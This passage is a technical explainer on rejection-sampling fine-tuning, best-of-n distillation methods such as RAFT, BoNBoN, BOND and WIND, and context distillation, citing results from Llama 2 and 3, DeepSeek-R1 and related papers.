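The margin $m$ is larger when the annotator rated the chosen answer significantly better. With a margin of 1, two equal scores give a loss of 1.31, compared with 0.69 without a margin, so training pushes the scores further apart. The margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear difference. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after finding that it helped less as the data grew.

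Meta trained the helpfulness reward model on all of its helpfulness comparisons, plus an equal amount of data drawn from its safety data and public datasets. It trained the safety reward model mostly on safety data, but included 10% helpfulness data, which improved accuracy on pairs where both answers were safe. Meta trained each model for only one pass through its data because longer training led to overfitting.

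The helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of comparisons in the helpfulness test set, and the safety reward model agreed with them on 64.5% in the safety test set. GPT-4, which was not trained for this task, scored 58.6% and 58.1% on the same sets. The helpfulness reward model did nearly as well as the safety reward model on safety comparisons, at 62.8%, but the safety reward model scored only 56.2% on helpfulness.

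These figures can support training because selection doesn't need a very accurate judge. If scores and human judgements follow a joint normal distribution, 63.2% agreement on pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.40. The highest-scoring of 16 answers would then be about 0.7 standard deviations above the average in human-judged quality, compared with 1.77 under a perfect judge. This probably understates the gain, because some of the disagreement comes from noise in the annotators' choices.

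After supervised fine-tuning, Meta produced five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a term Touvron and colleagues also use for rejection sampling. Before each new version, annotators compared answers from the latest models, and Meta retrained its reward models on the larger dataset to keep them accurate on the kind of answer the current model produced. The annotation also included the previous version, so Meta could directly compare old and new models on new prompts.

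In each round, the most recent model generated several answers to every prompt, and the best reward model available at the time selected one. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was used to generate answers. Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on the 70B model's selected answers. The 70B model was therefore trained mostly on-policy, meaning on text generated by itself or a recent version of itself, while the smaller models were trained off-policy, on another model's text. Touvron and colleagues left the effect of this difference to future work.

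The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives some indirect support for the shortcut. Small Qwen3 models that learned from the output probabilities of larger ones did better than small models that went through the full four-stage training, and needed a tenth of the computing time. But probabilities contain more information than a single selected answer, so the result may not apply to Meta's method.

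Touvron and colleagues estimated what selection could add by drawing up to 100 answers to each training prompt and plotting the highest and median reward. As they drew more answers, the median stayed flat while the maximum kept rising. They describe the gap between the curves as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best answer. But the same reward model both scores the answers and selects the best one, so the curves can't show how much of the gain people would notice.

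The best sampling temperature changed as training went on, so Touvron and colleagues recommend adjusting it progressively. For a model that had been through RLHF, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 answers, which is above the usual range. A temperature above 1 raises the probability of unlikely tokens. The best temperature may have changed because fine-tuning on the highest-scoring answers makes a model's answers more alike. If rewards are normally distributed and a model learns best-of-10 sampling perfectly, the standard deviation of its rewards falls to 59% of its earlier value. Answers in the next round then differ less in reward unless the developer raises the temperature.

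Meta used only rejection sampling until the fourth version. After that, it also applied proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that draws new answers after each small update to the model. Meta ran PPO on the checkpoint that rejection sampling had produced, then sampled again.

Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT more than half the time on both helpfulness and safety after the third version. These reward models might favour the model they had helped to train, so Touvron and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the answers. The lead was smaller, but the latest version still won more than 60% of comparisons. Human raters saw less of a difference. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, which included no coding or reasoning, the 70B model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost about a third.

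The improvement up to the third version shows that a chat model can get much better by these measures without PPO. It doesn't show how much selection contributed, since each round also brought more prompts and better reward models. Meta doesn't report the number of answers it sampled per prompt, which it calls $K$. Its curves go up to 100, but it may have used fewer in training. It gives a rule for combining the safety and helpfulness scores in PPO, but none for choosing the best answer in rejection sampling. It also doesn't report a controlled comparison of rejection sampling and PPO, with the same starting model, prompts and amount of computation.

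### Losing skills between rounds

Through RLHF-V3, Meta trained each model only on answers from the previous version. The models improved overall, but Touvron and colleagues noticed when reading the outputs that RLHF-V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. They then added top-scoring answers from all earlier rounds to the training data, and say that this solved the problem and improved performance considerably. They give no figures for the decline or the recovery.

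Touvron and colleagues discuss V3's loss of rhyming ability as forgetting, which normally means that new training overwrites an ability stored in the model's parameters. That may not be the whole explanation, because they also mention that each new version started again from the base model. In that case V3 had no skills from V2 to overwrite, and its training samples from V2 may have contained few good rhymes. Selection can only promote answers that the model already writes. If V2 seldom rhymed well, or if rhyme added little to the reward models' scores, the selected answers would rarely rhyme, and V3 would learn from those. Restoring older answers to the training data would help in either case, because some of them rhymed.

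Lin and colleagues measured forgetting systematically in a smaller model. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on conversations shared by ChatGPT users. They then ran repeated rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Unlike Meta, they started each round from the model produced by the previous one. During this training, they tested the model on common-sense questions, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation.

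As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense accuracy improved at first and then fell. The loss of ability from this kind of training is called the "alignment tax". Some of the drop in reading comprehension may be due to answer format, since the F1 score on those tests penalises extra words and a chat model may answer in full sentences. The decline in translation is harder to explain this way.

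Lin and colleagues tried several ways to limit the damage. They stopped training early, penalised changes to the parameters, restricted training to a small set of added parameters, and penalised differences between the new model's outputs and the old one's. All of these reduced forgetting, but also lowered the reward. The best compromise in nearly every case was to average the parameters from before and after the rejection-sampling rounds:

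$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Here $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the parameters before and after the rounds. A larger $\alpha$ preserves more of the reward but less of the old abilities. Lin and colleagues found that averaging the lower layers benefited both, so they improved the method by using different values of $\alpha$ for different parts of the network. They also confirmed the approach on the larger Mistral-7B.

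Averaging beat replay, the remedy closest to Meta's, on two of three benchmarks. Lin and colleagues replayed up to four times as much pretraining text as there was RLHF data, but that was only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, so it could hardly have covered every skill at risk. Meta replayed answers from earlier versions of the chat model, which were far fewer and much closer to what it wanted to preserve. The two results are compatible because replay probably works well for a recently lost skill that appears in the old samples, but poorly for the broad abilities that come from pretraining.

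### Llama 3 and the shift to checking answers

For Llama 3 (2024), Meta ran six rounds of training. In each round, the latest chat model, or a version specialised in the subject of the prompt, typically wrote between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked one. Meta fine-tuned the pretrained model on the selected answers, other synthetic data and a small amount of human-written material. It then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of PPO. DPO trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

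In later rounds, Meta also gave the model system prompts during sampling to obtain a particular tone, style or format. When the training example omits this prompt, the procedure combines rejection sampling with context distillation. The sampling temperature was lower than in Llama 2. For non-English prompts, Meta at first chose the temperature at random between 0.2 and 1, then settled on 0.6 in the last round because higher values sometimes made the model switch languages mid-answer.

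Meta found some limits to training a model on its own answers when it worked with programming data. The 8B and 70B models improved considerably when trained on a stronger model's code, but in early experiments, training the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own output did not help and could even make it worse. Meta addressed this by running the code and keeping only exchanges in which the final program passed all checks, including tests the model had written. When a program failed, the model could correct it. About a fifth of the solutions were wrong at first and right after correction.

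Any minimum score also risks filtering out too many difficult prompts. When Meta kept only code samples to which an earlier Llama 3 model gave full marks for correctness and style, benchmark results got worse, mainly for this reason. Meta recovered the loss by revising answers to the hardest prompts until they passed.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used correctness checks to select most of the fine-tuning data for its reasoning model R1. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that after a first stage of reinforcement learning, they had the model generate several answers to each of a large set of reasoning problems. They kept the correct answers, checking them with fixed rules where possible and otherwise with another model that compared each answer with a reference. They also removed reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. This left about 600,000 examples,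 to which they added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks. They fine-tuned on the combined data, then ran a final stage of reinforcement learning.

If the developer instead uses a correctness check and keeps every correct answer, the kept answers follow the model's own distribution, restricted to correct answers. This is rejection sampling in the older statistical sense, with an acceptance probability of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If the model solves a problem with probability $q$, the KL divergence of the restricted distribution from the original one is $\log(1/q)$, regardless of how many answers the developer draws.

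Extra draws still increase the chance of finding a correct answer. If each draw is correct with probability $q = 0.1$, eight draws include at least one correct answer 57% of the time. But extra draws also fill the dataset with easy problems, because a problem drawn $n$ times contributes $nq$ examples on average. Limiting the number of examples per prompt corrects for this. *ActICL* (2026) trains models to gather and use examples with images and text. Each model learns from 4,000 of its own full-score attempts, with at most two per query. One stated reason for using the model's own attempts is to keep the training examples within what it can already do.

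R1's results after its fine-tuning stage were mixed. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat quality, the model's win rate rose from 55.8% to 62.1%, and its score on a code-editing test rose from 25.6% to 44.8%. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, its score fell from 91.9% to 86.4%. Guo and colleagues attribute the two improvements to the added general and software-engineering data, so these gains are weak evidence that training on filtered reasoning helps. The last stage of reinforcement learning then raised the AlpacaEval win rate much further, to 87.6%.

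Smaller experiments have found modest gains or none. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) includes one round of fine-tuning a model on the answers it had rated highest among its own. This raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 8.7% to 9.6%. Its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, rose from 6.3% to 6.6%, which is within the margin of error. The paper used this method as a baseline for a rival method, and a model may well judge its own answers less accurately than a separate reward model would.

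*Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) reports a clearer failure, though in a recommendation system rather than a chat model. A model with 1.7 billion parameters generated eight responses to each of 6,000 prompts, and training used the first response to each prompt that ranked the correct item at the top. No checkpoint did better than the starting model on the development data. This may be partly because taking the first correct response gives no preference to better reasoning among the correct ones.

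The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), on a model that works with images and text, gives more favourable results. After the model had gone through reinforcement learning, a reward model selected its best answers for another round of supervised fine-tuning, and its average score on the OpenCompass benchmarks rose from 75.3 to 76.3. In another experiment, a model that went through a rejection-sampling round and then a second phase of reinforcement learning averaged 62.2 on mathematics, against 60.4 for reinforcement learning alone. The first model also had more training, which may account for some of the difference. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which successful answers from early reinforcement-learning runs are added to the fine-tuning data.

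Published recipes leave out much of what another team would need to repeat them. For R1's 600,000 reasoning examples, Guo and colleagues say only that they drew "multiple responses" per prompt. Meta gave a learning rate and a number of training steps for fine-tuning Llama 3, so Lambert's statement that no developer has released clear details of this step is a little too strong. But Meta's figures applied to the whole data mix, so they give little information about training on the selected answers.

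The answers in such datasets increasingly come from other models, even when the method keeps its name. *WebResearcher* (2025) uses the term "rejection sampling fine-tuning" for training a web-research agent on records that prompted language models produced and whose final answers exactly matched the reference. *K2-Horizon* (2026) fine-tunes three of its models after reinforcement learning instead of before it, as is usual, and mostly uses data from other companies' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. *Rufus-Air* (2026) does score the model's own answers with a reward model, but uses the scores for reinforcement learning instead of picking answers to imitate.

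## How does this compare with reinforcement learning and with newer ways to imitate best-of-n?

One round of fine-tuning on selected answers can at most match best-of-n sampling, because the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the best-of-n distribution $p_n$. Further rounds raise this limit, but shortfalls compound. Two perfect rounds of best-of-4 equal best-of-16, but if each round gets the model only as far as best-of-3, two rounds reach best-of-9. Reinforcement learning repeats sampling and training many more times, drawing new answers after every small update, so no fixed $n$ limits it.

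### Breadth against depth

Touvron and colleagues distinguish rejection sampling from PPO by breadth and depth. Rejection sampling draws many answers to each prompt from the model as it was at the start of the round. PPO typically draws one answer per prompt, from a model already updated on the previous batch.

The methods also differ in what they do with poor answers. REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1992 and the simplest of its family, changes the parameters in the direction

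$$(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes answer $y$ more probable, and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. The update makes answers that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely. A version called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) draws several answers to a prompt and uses the average score of the others as each answer's baseline.

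The table uses the four invented answers to the moon-landing request to show how the methods differ. Each weight measures how strongly training raises or lowers an answer's probability, leaving out any KL penalty.

| Answer | Score | Weight in rejection sampling | Weight in RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guide | −0.8 | 0 | −1.47 |
| The guide with a disclaimer | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Curt refusal | 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 |
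| Refusal with an explanation | 1.1 | 1 | 1.07 |

RLOO pushes the model hardest away from the plain guide, which rejection sampling discards. RLOO also gives the curt refusal some positive weight. Its updates depend on the size of the gaps between the scores, whereas rejection sampling depends only on which answer scored highest.

PPO treats each token as a separate decision and trains an additional model, the critic, to predict the eventual reward from a partly written answer. It also limits each update by clipping. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion, often 20%, from its value when the answer was sampled, moving it further in that direction no longer improves the loss. PPO typically keeps four models in memory at once: the chat model, a frozen copy for the KL penalty, the critic and the reward model. Rejection sampling can run its stages one after another,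 so its training stage needs only the chat model in memory.

DPO, which trains on a fixed set of comparisons, minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{p(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{p(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

which makes the chosen answer $y_c$ more likely relative to the rejected answer $y_r$ than it was under the original model $p$, with $\beta$ controlling how far the model may move.

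### Comparisons on chat and summaries

Dong and colleagues published rejection-sampling fine-tuning in 2023 as RAFT ("reward-ranked fine-tuning"), the name used in most head-to-head tests. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) compared RAFT with several alternatives on two older models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B. The models summarised posts from the TL;DR dataset and answered prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4 judged each model's answers to 1,000 test prompts against the datasets' reference answers. Here $k$ is the number of answers drawn per prompt at each step, and the figures are win rates in per cent.

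| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, $k=4$ | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, $k=4$ | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, $k=2$ | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, $k=2$ | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RAFT with four samples beat PPO and DPO on every task, and RLOO beat RAFT at the same number of samples. RLOO's advantage is clearest with two samples. With four, the gap in dialogue is 0.8 points on one model and 1.6 on the other, compared with a standard error of about 1.5 points for a win rate from 1,000 prompts. RLOO also did better with two samples than with four in one column, which is hard to explain except as noise in training or judging. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of samples slightly favors RLOO, because it computes gradients for every answer while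 RAFT computes them only for the best one.

PPO's result on Llama is weak evidence about PPO in general. The trained model's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RAFT and RLOO, so this run seems to have settled on very short replies. A team with more experience of tuning PPO might have got much better results, though the difficulty of tuning is part of the case against it. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that chat models rarely need PPO's safeguards against wild updates, because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens. Clipping, one of these safeguards, took effect less than 5% of the time in their runs, and removing it did no harm.

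Ahmadian and colleagues also tested the effect of unreliable scores by adding random noise to the reward model's outputs. At the two higher noise levels, RAFT's true training reward fell much further than RLOO's. RAFT learns only from the answer with the highest score, and noise can give that score to a worse answer. RLOO learns from all the answers, so some of the errors cancel.

Stronger KL penalties caused RAFT similar problems: it earned less reward than RLOO and moved further from the original model. RAFT can only apply the penalty by subtracting it from the scores before ranking, which changes the top-ranked response but doesn't directly limit how far the model moves. None of these experiments measured over-optimisation, so they can't show which method does more damage once the reward model's scores stop tracking quality.

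### Comparisons on mathematics

Selection looks stronger when a program can check the answers. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained two models on mathematics problems with known solutions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They drew four answers to each of 1,024 prompts, updated the model, and drew again. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on three mathematics benchmarks.

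| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | not reported |

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1. Like RLOO it compares the answers to one prompt with each other, subtracting their mean reward and then dividing by their standard deviation. RAFT++ adds two parts of PPO to RAFT. The model changes during the updates on each batch, so the samples gradually become out of date. RAFT++ corrects for this by weighting each token by

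$$s_t = \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{p_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the answer, and then clips $s_t$ as PPO does. It still learns only from the top-scoring answers.

RAFT++ finished 0.2 points behind GRPO on the first model and 0.8 behind on the second. With the weights but no clipping, it did worse than plain RAFT. Xiong and colleagues say this contradicts the finding in *Back to Basics* and suggest that rare but very large ratios are the cause. The two results may not conflict, since *Back to Basics* tested PPO on chat data, while RAFT++ was trained on mathematics without negative examples.

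RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed and fell behind. The entropy of its outputs, a measure of how varied they are, dropped much more quickly than GRPO's. Once a model solves a problem the same way nearly every time, the four answers it draws are too similar for selection to make much difference. Letting probabilities rise further before clipping kept the entropy higher and improved the later results, which supports this explanation.

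Wrong answers were less useful than one might expect. When all four answers to a prompt are wrong, REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1 makes all of them less likely but doesn't show the model a better answer. Removing such prompts improved REINFORCE more than any other single change, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's advantage comes from ignoring them. Subtracting the mean reward also gives these prompts a weight of zero, but in their own tests this change alone did not raise the reward, which fits their conclusion poorly.

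These results come from mathematics, where the reward is almost never wrong, and they may not carry over to chat. A reward model for chat has no clear line between right and wrong, and the top-scoring answer may be the one whose score is most inflated. RAFT in this experiment also drew fresh answers every 1,024 prompts. Meta's pipeline for Llama 2, which produced five versions of the model in all, went through far fewer rounds.

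### Do all these methods narrow the model?

Entropy falls under RAFT++, which discards rejected answers, but Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* that other methods also make a model's answers more alike. They model reasoning as a chain of steps, some of which the model takes readily and others only rarely. They prove that, without a KL penalty, REINFORCE, RAFT, PPO and GRPO all eventually drive the probability of the rare but valid paths towards zero. The model then becomes unable to solve problems that require one of those paths.

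One of their examples is comparing two decimal numbers. Reading the digits from left to right is often enough, but some questions, such as whether 0.8 + 3.1 exceeds 2.11 + 1.0, require calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this shortcut solves 90% of the problems and calculation solves the other 10%, and that the model uses each method half the time because it can't tell the two kinds of problem apart. If the model fits its training data perfectly, each round of fine-tuning on only correct answers multiplies the odds of using the shortcut by nine. After three rounds the odds are 729 to 1, and the model has almost stopped calculating.

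Bu and colleagues show that skipping easy questions or adding a KL penalty helps preserve the rare paths. Their model is small and built for proofs, and they explicitly do not claim that it applies directly to large language models. A real language model can often identify from the wording which problems need calculation, which would weaken the effect. The theorem is still a useful check on the experiments, because it implies that switching from RAFT to reinforcement learning may slow the narrowing without preventing it.

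### Why training on winners alone wastes data

Gui and colleagues found that fine-tuning Pythia-2.8b on best-of-8 answers improved it only marginally, even though the loss has the right minimum. They call the method data-inefficient. Some algebra suggests why. At the start of a round, the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ averages to zero over the model's own answers. The average update from training on winners therefore equals

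$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[(n u^{n-1} - 1)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $u$ is the answer's rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. With $n = 4$ the weight runs from −1 to 3 and is negative below about the 63rd percentile. So with unlimited data, training on winners pushes down the poor answers just as reinforcement learning does, without ever using them.

Training only on the winning answer to each prompt gives a much noisier update than also using the losers. Most of a winning answer, such as its grammar, topic and stock phrases, would also have appeared in the losers. Training makes all of it more likely, and the irrelevant parts average out only over many prompts. Contrasting the winner with a loser from the same prompt would cancel much of the shared content immediately.

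BoNBoN, the method that Gui and colleagues propose, uses the worst of the $n$ answers for this purpose. They first work out how strongly a true best-of-n model would favour the best answer over the worst. Compared with the original model, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities rises on average by

$$g_n = (n-1)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

This is 1 for $n = 2$, 5.5 for $n = 4$ and about 18.1 for $n = 8$. The contrastive part of the loss penalises the squared distance from that target:

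$$\left(\log \frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \mid x)}{p_\theta(y_{\text{worst}} \mid x)} - \log \frac{p(y_{\text{best}} \mid x)}{p(y_{\text{worst}} \mid x)} - g_n\right)^2$$

It has the same form as IPO, a relative of DPO, but the theory determines the strength of the push, which developers must tune in IPO.

The contrastive loss has its own weakness, because it only controls the ratio between the probabilities of the best and worst answers. The loss can be zero even if the best answer becomes much less likely, as long as the worst answer's probability falls further. The lost probability has to go to other text, and in practice this tended to be very long answers. BoNBoN prevents this by adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the best answer, which keeps that answer's probability up. Gui and colleagues gave the ordinary loss a weight of 0.005, at which the two losses contributed about equally.

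On dialogue prompts, BoNBoN with $n = 8$ won about 85% of comparisons with the starting model, while perfect imitation of best-of-8 would win 89%. DPO and IPO could reach a similar win rate, but at settings that nearly doubled the average answer length. Both methods also did better when trained on the best and worst of the model's own eight answers than on the dataset's original pairs, which other models had written.

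The same off-the-shelf reward model labelled the training data and judged which answers won. The experiment therefore shows that BoNBoN imitates best-of-n selection well, but not that people would prefer its answers. Gui and colleagues also did not compare BoNBoN with PPO or any other method that draws new answers during training, though they suggest that the reported advantage of such methods may be artificial. Their poor result for plain fine-tuning comes from a single round on one small model. RAFT did much better in the other two studies, where the model kept generating new answers.

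### BOND: matching the distribution during training

BOND, short for "best-of-n distillation", changes the training objective. Plain fine-tuning minimises the forward KL divergence, $D_{KL}(p_n \,\|\, p_\theta)$, which penalises the model for missing answers that best-of-n would return. The backward divergence, $D_{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_n)$, penalises it for writing answers that best-of-n would reject. Suppose best-of-n returns two good answers, A and B, almost equally often, and a bad answer, C, once in a thousand. Two imperfect models compare as follows.

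| Model's probabilities for A, B, C | Forward KL (nats) | Backward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

The forward divergence is lower for the first model, which gives the bad answer a fifth of the time, while the backward divergence is lower for the second, which almost never gives one of the good answers. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) minimises a weighted average of the two divergences, known as the Jeffreys divergence.

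The forward half is ordinary fine-tuning on winners. For the backward half, they rewrite best-of-n as a reinforcement-learning problem. Since $p_n$ is proportional to $p\,u^{n-1}$,

$$p_n(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, e^{(n-1)\log u}$$

This is the exact solution to maximising reward with a KL penalty, if the reward is $\log u$ and the penalty's weight is $1/(n-1)$. Choosing $n$ therefore sets the penalty's weight, which is 1/3 for best-of-4 and 1/15 for best-of-16. Because the reward is logarithmic, it strongly favours avoiding bad answers. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th increases the reward as much as moving from the 10th to the top.

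The developer estimates $u$ by drawing answers from the original model and counting how many score no higher than the answer being rated. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that a reward based on rank is harder to exploit than a raw score. Ranking would help against a few absurdly high scores, but not against a reward model that ranks a wrong answer highest.

The BOND paper tested its objective on summarising news articles with T5, an older Google language model. With $n = 8$ and equal weights on the forward and backward divergences, BOND came close to the best-of-8 distribution on both, while training on either divergence alone did well on only one. The model trained on the forward divergence alone, which is the usual rejection-sampling objective, did worse than the others on the average log-rank of its answers.

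A fixed $n$ also limited how far BOND could improve. Runs with $n$ set to 4, 8 and 16 all levelled off, starting with the smallest $n$. Sessa and colleagues then updated the reference model, or anchor, to the current model every 1,000 steps. With only 2 or 4 candidates at a time, the rewards kept rising, and the model gained about as much reward per unit of KL divergence as in the fixed runs. This supports the arithmetic of repeated rounds, at least on one task with one reward model.

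J-BOND, the practical version, needs three answers per prompt, one from the current model and two from the anchor. The better anchor answer serves as the example for ordinary fine-tuning. The current model's answer receives a reward of $-\log 16$ if it scores below both anchor answers and 0 otherwise. The number 16 makes the reward right on average for a median answer, which loses to both with probability 1/4:

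$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times (-\log 16) = -\log 2 = \log 0.5$$

The anchor's parameters are a slowly moving average of the current model's. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, this gave the same reward as replacing the anchor every 50 steps, with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model. J-BOND also achieved higher reward at a given divergence than REINFORCE did at any of four penalty strengths. The scores came from the reward model used in training, so they show how efficiently each method optimises that reward but don't show which model people would prefer.

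Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that J-BOND was used to fine-tune Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1. They note that the 7B Gemma 1.1 beat Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct on safety and instruction following. But the two models also differ in pretraining and data, so BOND may account for little of the difference in performance.

### WIND: two answers per prompt

WIND, which Yang and colleagues named after "win rate dominance", aims for nearly the same end point as repeated best-of-n training, at a lower cost. Without a KL penalty, each ideal update is

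$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto p_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta u}$$

where $u$ is now the probability that $y$ beats a fresh answer from the current model $p_t$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This is the same exponential weighting by rank that gives the best win rate for a given KL divergence. With a penalty, the update also pulls the model back towards its starting point.

To estimate $u$, WIND draws two answers per prompt and uses the result of a single comparison, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, as the target for a squared-error loss. If answers of some kind win 70% of the time, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.7, so the model can learn the win rate from single results spread over many prompts. SPPO, an earlier method in which a model competes with itself, draws several answers per prompt and compares them all.

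Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WIND, SPPO and a variant of J-BOND for three iterations of 20,000 prompts each. A separate model that compares answers in pairs acted as the judge. After the third iteration the scores were:

| Benchmark | WIND | SPPO | J-BOND variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics, %) | 77.2 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense, %) | 79.3 | 80.9 | 77.4 |
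| MMLU (general knowledge, %) | 65.9 | 65.6 | 65.8 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 8.20 | 7.91 | 7.78 |

WIND also spent much less time generating data than SPPO. Its conversation score rose with each iteration, while the scores of the other two methods fell. However, SPPO scored 8.03 after one iteration, so stopping it early would have closed much of the gap. The differences on MMLU are negligible. WIND did better than two similar methods, but Yang and colleagues don't report scores for the starting model or for plain fine-tuning on selected answers, so the results don't show how much WIND would improve on that simpler method.

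## How does context distillation put a prompt's effect into the weights?

Askell and colleagues saw two problems with making a prompt permanent by fine-tuning the model on the prompt's text. Their prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations, and a model trained on so little text can overfit and lose other abilities. Training on a text also has a different effect from placing it in the context.

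They illustrate the difference with counting. A model given the numbers 1 through 63 assigns a very high probability to 64 as the next token. A model fine-tuned on the same sequence and then given an empty context does not. With enough training, it becomes very confident at continuing a count that has already started, but it does not learn to start one at 64.

Fine-tuning on a text $C$ shifts $P(X)$, the model's distribution over texts in general, towards texts like $C$. Conditioning on $C$ gives $P(X \mid C)$, the distribution over the text that follows $C$. Fine-tuning on the assistant prompt makes its 14 conversations more likely, along with their topics and the invented users' messages. The developer instead wants the model to behave as it would in a fifteenth conversation that followed them.

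### Matching the prompted model

In context distillation, the copy of the model that sees the prompt is the teacher, and the copy in training, which does not see it, is the student. In ordinary distillation the teacher is a different model, usually a larger one. Here both can start with the same parameters and differ only in what they receive as input. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C) \,\|\, p_\theta(X)\big)$$

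where $p_0$ is the initial model, which stays fixed, and $X$ is text from a large corpus. In practice the loss compares two distributions over the next token at every position in the text:

$$\sum_t D_{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid C, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\big)$$

The teacher supplies a target for whatever text the developer feeds in.

Askell and colleagues used equal parts of ordinary pretraining text and questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They put the label "Assistant" before the Stack Exchange answers so that the data would resemble a conversation. They then put the prompt, followed by the marker for a new conversation, before each piece of text and ran the model once over the result. The prompt left only about 1,500 tokens of the context window for the text.

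The model's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so storing a full distribution at every position would take a lot of space. The researchers kept the 50 most probable tokens with their log-probabilities and combined the rest into a single extra category. They trained the student on the KL divergence over these 51 categories. The approximation leaves out only differences in how the teacher and student divide the remaining probability among the unlikely tokens. If the top 50 tokens have 98% of the probability, those differences would have a weight of 2% in the full divergence.

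The teacher was always the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, while the students ranged from 13 million to 52 billion. The smaller students therefore learned from a larger model as well as from a prompt, so only the 52B student's results isolate the effect of the prompt. A large teacher may well have been the better choice, since the prompt made small models worse at coding tests but improved the 13B and 52B models.

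### What the 2021 experiments found

To measure toxicity, Askell and colleagues had each model write 25 short continuations for each of 1,000 sentence openings, half of them labelled toxic, and scored the continuations with an automatic detector. Without prompting or distillation, larger models wrote more toxic text. On the non-toxic openings, prompting and distillation reduced toxicity by similar amounts. On the toxic openings, the reduction grew with model size and became large at about 12 billion parameters, where distillation worked about as well as the prompt.

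The comparison with the plain model makes both methods look better than they are, because the researchers asked the prompted and distilled models for a non-toxic completion but gave the plain model only the opening of the sentence. The comparison between prompting and distillation is fairer, because both models received the same request.

On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt and distillation each reduced accuracy slightly, and the loss varied little with model size. Differences in spacing and punctuation between versions of the test affected accuracy far more.

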